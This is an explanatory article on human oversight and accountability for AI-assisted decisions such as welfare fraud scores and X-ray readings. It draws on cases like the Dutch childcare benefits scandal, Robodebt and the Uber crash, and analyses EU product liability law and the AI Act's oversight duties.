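# Accountability and Human Oversight of AI Decisions: Why Overseers Need Context as Well as Conclusions

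## What are human oversight and accountability?

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Both apply to AI-assisted decisions, in which a person receives a score, recommendation or draft from an AI system and then decides on somebody's benefit claim, loan, diagnosis or job application. Many laws let the system advise but leave a person or an organisation answerable for the decision. This works only if the person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one, which depends heavily on what she can see besides the recommendation itself.

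Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim and the screen reads "high risk of fraud, 0.82". To stop the payments she must sign, and her name will be on the letter. She does not know:

- what the 0.82 measures. It could mean that 82 in 100 claims like this one turn out to be fraudulent, or it could be a position on a scale with no such meaning. "Fraud" might be a loose label for any mistake on the form.
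- which facts about the claimant went into the number, and whether they are correct
- which facts never reached the system, such as a separation last month
- what it was about this claim that pushed the number up
- how firm the estimate is: the system may have learned from thousands of similar claims or from a handful
- where the system tends to fail, and for whom.

The context of an output consists of the inputs used and missing, the reasons in this case, the uncertainty and the system's known limits. The reviewer has only a bare conclusion, an output without its basis. A longer output can still be a bare conclusion, such as "this claim shows several risk indicators". She can read the file herself, but then she is redoing the assessment with a suspicion she cannot trace to anything on the page.

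The caseworker is invented, but her screen resembles real ones. Until the beginning of 2022, the Municipality of Rotterdam scored welfare recipients from 0 (probably lawful) to 1 (probably unlawful) and called the highest scorers in for an interview. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the score was based on 315 inputs, including age, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' subjective assessments. In Britain, the benefits department uses a model to score almost a million claims for advance payments a year, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, cited by Computer Weekly.

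In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities adopted a model to screen applications for childcare benefit. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model added up points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and sent the highest-scoring applications to a civil servant for manual review. The civil servant could label an application fraudulent but received no information about why it had scored high. The model also estimated only the risk that an application was inaccurate, not the risk that it was fraudulent. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, some over a missing signature, and the cabinet fell over the scandal in January 2021. Besides the model, Amnesty lists harsh recovery rules, rigid readings of the law and officials who ignored warnings among the causes.

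Context may also contain less than the caseworker hopes. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) objects that risk scores of this kind rest mainly on group statistics rather than on behaviour that concretely indicates fraud. If that is right, a caseworker who wants to know what this particular claimant did may not be able to find out from the system.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

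People use "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word had come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it more narrowly, as a relation between an actor (a person or an organisation) and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The caseworker's forums would include her manager, an auditor, an ombudsman and the court that hears the claimant's appeal.

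The consequences need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is merely passing on information. They include fines, disciplinary measures, bad publicity and the forum blocking the decision. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency and control. Transparency is not enough for accountability, because an office can publish everything about its model without anyone in particular questioning it. Control is broader and includes using orders, budgets and incentives to steer conduct in advance, without anybody having to justify anything, whereas accountability mostly concerns past conduct.

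Overseers need more than a conclusion to justify a decision. If a tribunal asks the caseworker why she stopped the payments, she can report that the score was 0.82. That explains what she did but does not justify it, because she cannot say why she should have trusted the score.

Her signature also makes it seem easier than it is to decide who should answer for the decision. A supplier built the model, someone in the office chose the score above which a claim counts as high risk, and a manager set the number of files she must close each day. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Courts and auditors often get round it by holding the whole organisation to account. They can also start with the official at the top, or try to judge each person by their contribution. Bovens thinks this last approach is morally the most adequate, and under it someone who saw only a number contributed rather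 little.

Moral responsibility differs from accountability. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person is morally responsible for something if she has the power to affect it, knows enough about her situation, and can choose what to do and carry it through. They warn against using this as a legal definition, since the law varies by field and by country. Legal liability is exposure to a legal remedy or penalty, such as damages or a fine. In Bovens's scheme, it is one of the consequences an actor may face.

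Accountability, moral responsibility and liability do not always fall on the same party. Suppose the office wrongly stopped the claimant's payments. The caseworker is accountable because her manager can demand an explanation. She may carry little moral responsibility if nothing on the screen or in the file could have warned her. The office may owe the claimant money regardless of who was to blame.

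### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of oversight often refer to people "in the loop" and "on the loop" without an agreed difference between the terms. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, proposed distinguishing them by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision is made, and on the loop if the system's decision takes effect anyway but the person could have stopped or changed it.

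A caseworker who must sign before payments stop is a gate. If the office changes the software so that payments stop at midnight unless she cancels the order, she becomes a switch, although her screen may look almost the same. Baum and Laux think these two arrangements differ in kind, and that older scales of automation hide this by ranking them as neighbouring steps, with slightly more machine authority in the second.

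A person on the loop does not have to watch the system live. She can review its logs every week and have it corrected for the future, or set limits on it before it runs. But only someone who can act before a decision takes effect can change that decision.

Neither position makes someone an overseer. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. They add that oversight in this sense is always an on-the-loop role. The overseer stands outside routine decision-making and corrects it.

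Someone who must click "approve" on every file before a letter goes out may still oversee nothing. If she approves whatever arrives, the claimants get exactly the decisions that the system would have produced alone. A colleague who reads ninety files properly, finds nothing wrong and approves them all also changes no outcome, but she is overseeing because she would have stopped a bad decision. An auditor who has only the list of approvals cannot tell which of them was overseeing.

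Official usage is looser. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes human oversight as active involvement in supervising a system, assessing its outputs and, where necessary, overriding, suspending or disregarding them. This definition covers a person in either position. The difference is partly about words, since approving an output by reflex is not enough on either account.

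An office with nobody to spare may assign the caseworker who decides claims to catch the system's errors as well. Baum and Laux see this as a design problem, though not a contradiction. The caseworker is part of the process she is supposed to watch from outside, and the familiarity that helps her run it well can take away the distance she needs to criticise it. Her interests may also conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who must invite the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings. The recruiter cannot do both well if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

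Baum and Laux offer two partial remedies, though they do not think either removes the tension. An organisation can add a separate layer of oversight, in which someone who does not decide claims looks for patterns across many of them. It can also build the software to show the caseworker where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this they derive four conditions that an overseer such as the caseworker needs to meet to do the job well: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts the same four.

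Causal power means the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A "reject" button is not enough if rejected files go to a supervisor who approves them anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options. Something similar happened in Poland, where the public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

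Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, but she does need a fair idea of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what will happen to the claimant if she signs or refuses. Sterz and colleagues point out that understanding the inputs can matter as much as understanding the output. Epistemic access is the condition that a bare conclusion most plainly fails to meet. If she sees only "0.82", she may have full power to refuse but can't tell when she should.

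Time matters here as well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. Among other things, participants wanted a clear account of their duties and some insight into what the AI could do and how it reached its grades. The workshops were small and dealt with grading rather than welfare, but staff overseeing AI in a benefits office might reasonably want the same things.

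In this framework, self-control means that the caseworker is able to decide on any of the actions open to her and then follow through. Exhaustion or boredom can take that ability away. If the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, oversight fails however good her character is, and the remedy is to redesign the job. The EDPS checklist therefore includes a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during oversight.

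An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to the other interests involved. She can lack these intentions without being malicious. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and the discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices but failed to do so, which the EDPS attributes to targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

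Accountability can distort an overseer's intentions, although Sterz and colleagues expect that people who feel answerable will often pay closer attention. For example, the caseworker might have to file a report each time she overrides the score, but not when she agrees with it. If she doubts that she could defend an override in writing, she may let a score stand that she believes is wrong. More context would help her by giving her something to write in the report.

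All four conditions come in degrees, and the paper does not specify how much of each is enough in a given setting. This is a gap for anyone who has to certify that oversight works. The first three conditions are the same ones that make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. By withholding context, the benefits office therefore takes away much of the caseworker's moral responsibility for the errors she is there to catch, even though she remains accountable for them.

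### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough scrutiny. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition from earlier research, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It differs from overreliance, which is the act of accepting wrong advice. A biased overseer can go for months without overrelying if the system happens to be right.

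That is also how the habit forms. If the last two hundred scores proved correct, the caseworker can reasonably spend less time on the next one and more on the rest of her work. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is especially likely with reliable systems, and that a long run without bad consequences can produce what psychologists call learned carelessness. By then she may have stopped looking for the information that would expose an error, even if the office provides it.

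The EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, no matter who signs it. It therefore advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to oversee the system as though it were deciding on its own.

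## Why does the law hold a person responsible?

There are several reasons for laws that let an AI system advise but hold someone else responsible for the decision. Some require only an organisation that a court can fine or order to pay. Others require a human being, though not necessarily the caseworker who signed the decision letter.

### Four reasons for accountability

The simplest reason is that a machine cannot be held to account. Fining a fraud-detection model would achieve nothing, and an apology from it would do little for a claimant who lost her benefits. According to *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026), most philosophers hold that AI systems cannot bear responsibility because they lack such things as freedom and the ability to act for reasons. This does not settle which of the people and organisations around the machine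 should be responsible. Holding an organisation liable is enough, because a court can fine a company and the company can send someone to explain what happened.

Liability also gives someone a motive to take care. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, whose hiring system ranks an applicant called April last because she is a Black woman. If April can rightly blame Herbert for rejecting her, he has a reason to check the ranking before following it. Baum and colleagues argue that the people who built or bought the system may not have the same motive, because they may have had no way to foresee the discrimination. Or perhaps only someone at the developer is at fault, and then every firm that uses the system can be careless without being blamed.

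That reply succeeds against liability for fault, but it is much weaker against a rule that makes the hiring firm pay whether or not anyone was careless. Such a rule would give the firm a motive to test the system, replace it or allow Herbert more time. Blaming Herbert as well is useful mainly where only he could have noticed the mistake.

Another reason is that the affected person is owed an answer. Buddeberg treats responsibility as a practice of justification, in which people give reasons to those whom their actions affect. Baum and colleagues compare April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. Berta has nobody to blame, but people set up and used the system that harmed April. Baum and colleagues think April should be able to demand that someone admit the wrong, apologise and make amends. They concede that requiring someone only to give reasons and express regret might do some of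 this.

An organisation can give reasons and reopen a case only through people. April needs to reach somebody who can understand her objection and has the authority to change the result. That person doesn't have to be Herbert, and a colleague with no stake in the first decision might well review the case better. So this reason requires a competent human reviewer when someone complains, but not an overseer for every decision.

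The law has a further reason to hold a person responsible when a public body makes the decision. A benefits office can stop payments only because a law gives it that power, and citizens control the power through the officials and ministers who hold it. Damages from a software supplier cannot replace that accountability, because paying for a wrong decision does not give the supplier any right to make it. However, the office-holder who answers for a decision can be far above the individual case, as when the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal.

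Together, these reasons require an organisation that pays, someone who can reconsider a contested decision and, in government, a named holder of the power. None of them by itself requires an individual to check each output. Requiring an individual overseer as well takes a further argument, which philosophers have offered.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm. Suppose Herbert's company takes him out of the process and lets the system reject applicants on its own. If the system then rejects April, no person made that decision, so nobody is directly responsible. Someone might still be indirectly responsible because of an earlier fault, such as buying the system without testing it.

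Baum and colleagues doubt that this will usually work. Many people contribute to a system, which creates the "problem of many hands", and perhaps none of them was at fault. A well-tested system can still go wrong when unusual features of a case combine. Developers often have no data on protected characteristics such as sexual orientation, so they cannot easily test for bias, and good overall statistics can hide it. The system might even be the least biased that anyone could build and still treat a small group unfairly. April would then have been wronged through no fault of the system's makers.

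They propose keeping a human in the loop, but say she can bear the responsibility only if she has access to the system's reasons. They allow exceptions. Driverless cars might prove so much safer than human drivers, and leave so little time for a handover, that society should accept the gap in responsibility. For film recommendations, the stakes are too low to justify the effort.

The law can also make sure that somebody pays through strict liability, under which a party owes compensation even if it did nothing wrong. For example, a car's registered keeper must pay for the damage the car does. Baum and colleagues accept that this could settle legal accountability where moral responsibility is missing. It would still leave a gap in blame, which may not matter much to April if she mainly wants compensation. If she wants someone to own up, a human in the loop helps only if he was in a position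 to decide better, which he wasn't if he saw only a ranking.

### The moral crumple zone

A human in the loop can also get too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared such a person to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash and protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what happened.

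On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel and was supposed to intervene in an emergency, which put her on the loop. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever its own system was driving. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

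The Board found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. But prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

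The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez could have braked, and she was not watching the road. Baum and colleagues call the operator the most salient candidate for responsibility in this crash, though not the only one. But how easily a person can be identified is a poor measure of how much they contributed. Uber had designed a job in which one person watches the road for hours while the car almost never needs help, and the Board, in its findings, treated her inattention as something the company should have planned for.

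Loss of control is harder to see in office work than in a car. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the system changes what she attends to and how confident she feels. A caseworker's signature on a file marked "high risk of fraud" does not show how the system affected her attention or confidence.

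### Who can be liable to whom

Suppose that in 2027 a hospital in an EU country buys an AI tool that reads X-rays. The tool marks a scan as normal. A doctor agrees and sends the patient home, and the untreated fracture leaves him with a permanent injury. The patient may have claims against the provider that made the tool, the hospital that deployed it and perhaps the doctor.

His claim against the provider would rest on the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers, who are liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market from that date.

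The patient must prove that the tool was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. One wrong reading is not enough to prove a defect, because a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under the Directive, warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, and a product's foreseeable use can include misuse caused by a lack of concentration. A provider who knows that busy doctors will stop checking may therefore find it hard to blame them by citing an instruction in the manual to check.

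Proof is the main obstacle, and several rules in the text published by the Council of the EU deal with it:

- If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the provider to present the evidence in an understandable form.
- If the provider does not disclose it, the court presumes that the tool was defective. The same presumption follows if the tool breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, for instance because it lacked a logging function that the law required.
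- If the tool was defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. He does not have to explain how the AI system works.

The provider can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

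If the tool was defective and the doctor was also careless, the provider still owes the patient the full amount, because a third party's act or omission does not reduce the provider's liability. The provider therefore cannot use the doctor as a moral crumple zone to reduce what it pays the patient. But the Directive does not change national rules on contribution, so the provider may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. If a faulty component from another supplier caused the defect, the patient can also claim from that supplier, and whichever company pays him can claim against the other.

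The hospital's liability depends mostly on national law. The patient might argue that it breached its contract with him, or that it was negligent in giving one doctor too many scans to check. Employers are commonly liable for their staff's negligence, so he may have little reason to sue the doctor personally. Her employer or professional body could still discipline her. The hospital can also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the tool and puts it into service.

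The caseworker's claimant would fare much worse. The Directive compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. Someone who wrongly loses three months of benefits, or a job offer, has to rely on other laws, some of which Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) describe in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*. Data protection law gives individuals the right to bring claims. Under equality law, the burden of proof shifts to the other side once an applicant establishes a preliminary case of discrimination. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier find that both routes are hard to use in practice, partly because of the problem of many hands.

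National differences will also affect what victims can prove. A late-summer survey of member states by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished implementing the Directive. Finland and Sweden were proposing less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could help claimants but may conflict with the Directive. Germany published its law in October. Ireland had still not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a similar extension of strict liability to software and AI, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

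### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law for claims outside product liability (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). It would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality for people harmed by AI systems and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. These changes would have mattered most in claims against a deployer, where the victim often has to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm.

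The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025). The withdrawal became official that October. Governments had opposed the proposal, and Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary.

*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which the Commission defended the withdrawal against lawmakers who wanted the proposal back. The Commission's representative, Jozef Síkela, blamed reluctance among national governments and said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already address some of the same problems. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had objected in an earlier interview that fines under the Act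 punish a company without compensating its victims, and that fault and causation remain hard to prove. Benifei's position is stronger for losses like the claimant's, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover them and a fine paid to the state does not restore her benefits.

### Why the responsible body may lack the evidence

A court can only order a party to hand over records that exist. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), points out that an AI-assisted decision has many parts, which often belong to different organisations. For example, one company may supply the model and another the data, while a lender sets its own rules and has staff who can step in. The organisation that has to explain the decision may hold records only of its own part.

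Many companies log the inputs and outputs of an AI service but often not the model version, the instructions the model received, the documents it retrieved or the threshold that turned a score into a "decline". If a lender rejects an applicant in spring and she complains in autumn, the supplier may have updated or replaced the model in between. Running her details through the system again may produce a different answer, and without those records nobody can say which configuration produced the first one.

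Germany's new product liability law lets courts order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and software companies, as well as from the defendant, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). But a third party can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal does not lead the court to presume a defect. If a dispute depends on source code or training data, the court can appoint an expert to examine the material before the other side sees it. These powers apply only in product liability cases, and they help only if the evidence exists.

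The overseer needs these records too. If the hospital asks the doctor why she missed the fracture, her best defence may be that the tool showed her "normal" with high confidence and no warning. She cannot prove this unless someone saved what was on her screen.

### Would heavier penalties make overseers more careful?

It is tempting to conclude that overseers should simply face harsher consequences when they let an error through. A small calculation shows why this can misfire. Let *p* be the overseer's estimate of the chance that an output is wrong. Let *A* be the cost to her of accepting a wrong output and *B* the cost to her of overriding a right one. If she only wants to keep her own expected cost down, she overrides when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

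*p* > *B* / (*A* + *B*).

If the office penalizes missed errors and mistaken overrides equally, she overrides when she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. If it penalizes missed errors nine times as heavily, her threshold for overriding falls to a 10% chance of error. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases and she has only its conclusions to go on. Every case then looks 5% likely to be wrong, so she accepts them all. If the office raises the penalty for missed errors to more than 19 times that for mistaken overrides, her threshold drops below 5% and she rejects them all, although 95% of them are right. The higher penalty moves her from deference to defensive overriding without helping her find the errors.

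With context, her estimates differ from case to case. She might see a 60% chance of error in one file and 1% in most of the others. The same penalty can then make her override the system on the right file. A penalty may also make her work harder, which the calculation leaves out, but extra effort helps only if she has something to discover. If her managers treat "the system recommended it" as an excuse, she risks little by accepting a wrong output, and the threat of a penalty makes her defer more.

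Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models a different penalty, which falls on a company that sells AI-assisted work and promises that competent humans vouch for it. Clients cannot see whether this is true, so the company pledges to pay if the work fails. If a client can prove a failure only half the time, the pledge must be at least twice the value of the work to make clients whole on average. If the AI that checks the work shares a base model with the AI that produced it, the two may make the same mistakes, which makes failures harder to prove and requires a larger pledge.

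But courts may refuse to enforce a pledge far above the client's actual loss because they consider it a penalty. English courts can allow more if the clause protects a legitimate interest, which here would be keeping human oversight effective. In Bauer's model, courts recognise this interest only if such pledges already work in the market, and the pledges work only if courts enforce them. A legal system can therefore settle into either enforcing large pledges or allowing only compensation. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calibrated the model from legal sources and knows of no court that has yet recognised this interest. The result also concerns companies, which can insure themselves and redesign the work, while an employee who oversees a system can usually do neither.

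Staff in the recorded cases mostly deferred to the system. In the Polish employment service and in Robodebt, they were under pressure not to intervene. These cases show that staff respond to pressure at work, but nobody varied the penalty for a missed error, so we cannot infer from them how large a penalty would produce care and how large a penalty would produce blanket refusals. To support the value of blame, Baum and colleagues cite experiments by Fehr and Gächter (2002) in which players could punish others for contributing too little to a common pot. Those players knew exactly what they were supposed to do, unlike an overseer who is given only a conclusion.

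It may be more useful to ensure that overseers don't suffer for a justified override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding should not harm the careers of staff whose throughput is measured. Many causes of automation bias lie outside the overseer's control. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some come from the design of the system, which the provider controls, and others from the organisation of the work, which the deployer controls. A penalty on the provider or deployer therefore falls on someone who can change the screen or the workload.

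## What must an overseer understand under EU and UK law?

No provision of EU or UK law plainly entitles an overseer to the reasons behind each output she checks. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists what an overseer must be able to do and largely leaves the provider to work out what she needs to do it. Data protection law protects the person the decision affects, but it matters to the overseer because different rules apply if her part in the decision was only a formality.

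### The five abilities in Article 14

The AI Act's strictest rules for permitted uses apply to high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and systems that are part of products EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five abilities the overseer must have, "as appropriate and proportionate".

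The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that she notices when something goes wrong. The benefits caseworker looking at a score of 0.82 needs to know how often such scores are wrong and for which claimants they are least reliable. To spot an anomaly, she also needs to know what is normal. If 4% of claims usually score above 0.8 and one Monday 12% do, either the claims or the system has changed, but nobody could tell this from a single file.

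The overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias. She can learn from a warning in the manual that the bias exists, but to find out whether it affects her own work she would need feedback, such as how many of the scores she accepted later turned out to be wrong.

She must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". At a minimum, she needs to know what 0.82 measures. The word "available" is a concession that a system may come without any such tools.

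The overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This requirement mainly gives her a power, but to use it in the right case she needs some sign that the score is wrong, such as an out-of-date income figure among the inputs.

She must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state. To do this, she has to know what will happen after she intervenes or stops it. For example, if stopping the model also freezes every payment waiting for a score, the halt is not safe for the claimants.

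Article 14 is much more specific about one use of AI, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for the police and for migration and border authorities. The legislators were therefore willing to prescribe a procedure, but they did not prescribe what a reviewer must see next to each output.

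### What the provider and deployer must supply

Much of the overseer's information will come from the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also describe the oversight measures. The provider has to report performance for particular groups and specify the input data only "when appropriate", and to describe the system's ability to help explain its outputs only "where applicable".

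The caseworker should learn from these instructions what the system's known limits are and how uncertain its scores are on average, but not how uncertain this score is. She may also learn which inputs the system uses, but she won't learn whether it had the right facts about this claimant. The provider may have to state whether the system can help to explain its outputs, but that statement would not give her the reasons for this one.

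The provider may not have all the information either. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn the Act's requirements into questions for providers. They chose the hard case of a recruitment system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The firm that sells the system must ensure that the system complies with the Act, but the firm depends on the model's developer for technical details that the developer may keep secret. Punzi and colleagues warn that this lack of information also affects the deployer, who may struggle to oversee the system meaningfully, and ultimately the applicants.

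The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article sets no minimum time per case, but "necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to read the file. Deployers must also ensure that the input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them.

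It must keep the system's logs, as far as it controls them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. If it keeps them only for the minimum period, a job applicant who complains seven months after a rejection may find that the logs are gone.

A weaker training duty already applies to all AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 4 of the Act. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Under Article 26, by contrast, someone without the necessary competence should not be an overseer.

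### Must the overseer receive reasons in each case?

The argument for such a duty starts with the word "effectively" in Article 14. The caseworker cannot sensibly decide whether to override a score "in any particular situation" if nothing distinguishes one claim scored 0.82 from another. Article 13 also requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, and a benefits office uses that output one claim at a time.

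The argument against it is that the conditions in both articles ("as appropriate", "where applicable", "available") allow systems that cannot give reasons. The legislators could have required an explanation of each individual decision here, as they did for the affected person in Article 86 and for platform workers in a separate directive. A provider could add that the caseworker can compare the score with the claimant's file and use accuracy figures to decide how much weight to give the score. With a very complex model, a short list of reasons might also mislead her.

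The duty is probably best read as depending on the task. If overseers cannot find a system's errors without information from the system about the individual case, a bare score such as 0.82 does not enable effective oversight, however good the manual is. The provider may not owe them more if they can find the errors from the case file alone. The legal question is therefore partly empirical, and a provider cannot answer it without testing its screen with real caseworkers.

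AI agents raise a further difficulty because they carry out a series of actions instead of producing one score. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring a graduated choice of the kind of oversight an agent needs in each instance. It finds that no existing infrastructure for controlling agents while they run can make this choice.

### Awareness of automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names, and as far as the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law named one. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, they object that the Act requires awareness of the bias but does not require anyone to reduce it. Providers may well conclude that a paragraph in the instructions is enough, but a caseworker who understands automation bias can still approve whatever the system recommends.

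The rule is also hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind. An authority would usually need many decisions to show a bias, since even careful people make mistakes. It could recreate the working conditions in an experiment, but that would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical route for now. A psychologist could examine what the overseers had learned about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

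To prove that an overseer was biased, the authority also has to know what she should have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from earlier research on hiring. The provider treats a selection as unfair if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer lets the result stand. She may have deferred to the system, or she may have decided that a difference of one applicant does not show unfairness. EU discrimination law would not bind her to the provider's threshold.

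Another problem is that Article 14 gives this duty only to the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should extend it to deployers, as far as they control the causes of the bias. They also argue that measures to raise awareness must work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Providers might then overcorrect and design systems that encourage overseers to reject too many results. Those mistakes would harm the deployer and the people whose correct results the overseers rejected.

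Their point about proof is strongest for disputes about past decisions. Before a system goes into use, its provider or deployer can give overseers outputs that contain known errors and count how many they catch. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test.

### When these duties begin

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, along with the other rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act.

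| System | Start date | If the same model is already on the market by then |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | The rules apply only after a significant change to its design |
| Systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | The rules apply only after a significant change to its design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | One of the two dates above | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |

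The last column matters because a private hospital that buys an X-ray tool in 2027 can keep using it after August 2028 without Article 14 ever applying, as long as the provider does not significantly change the design. A benefits office that already scores claims has until August 2030 to comply.

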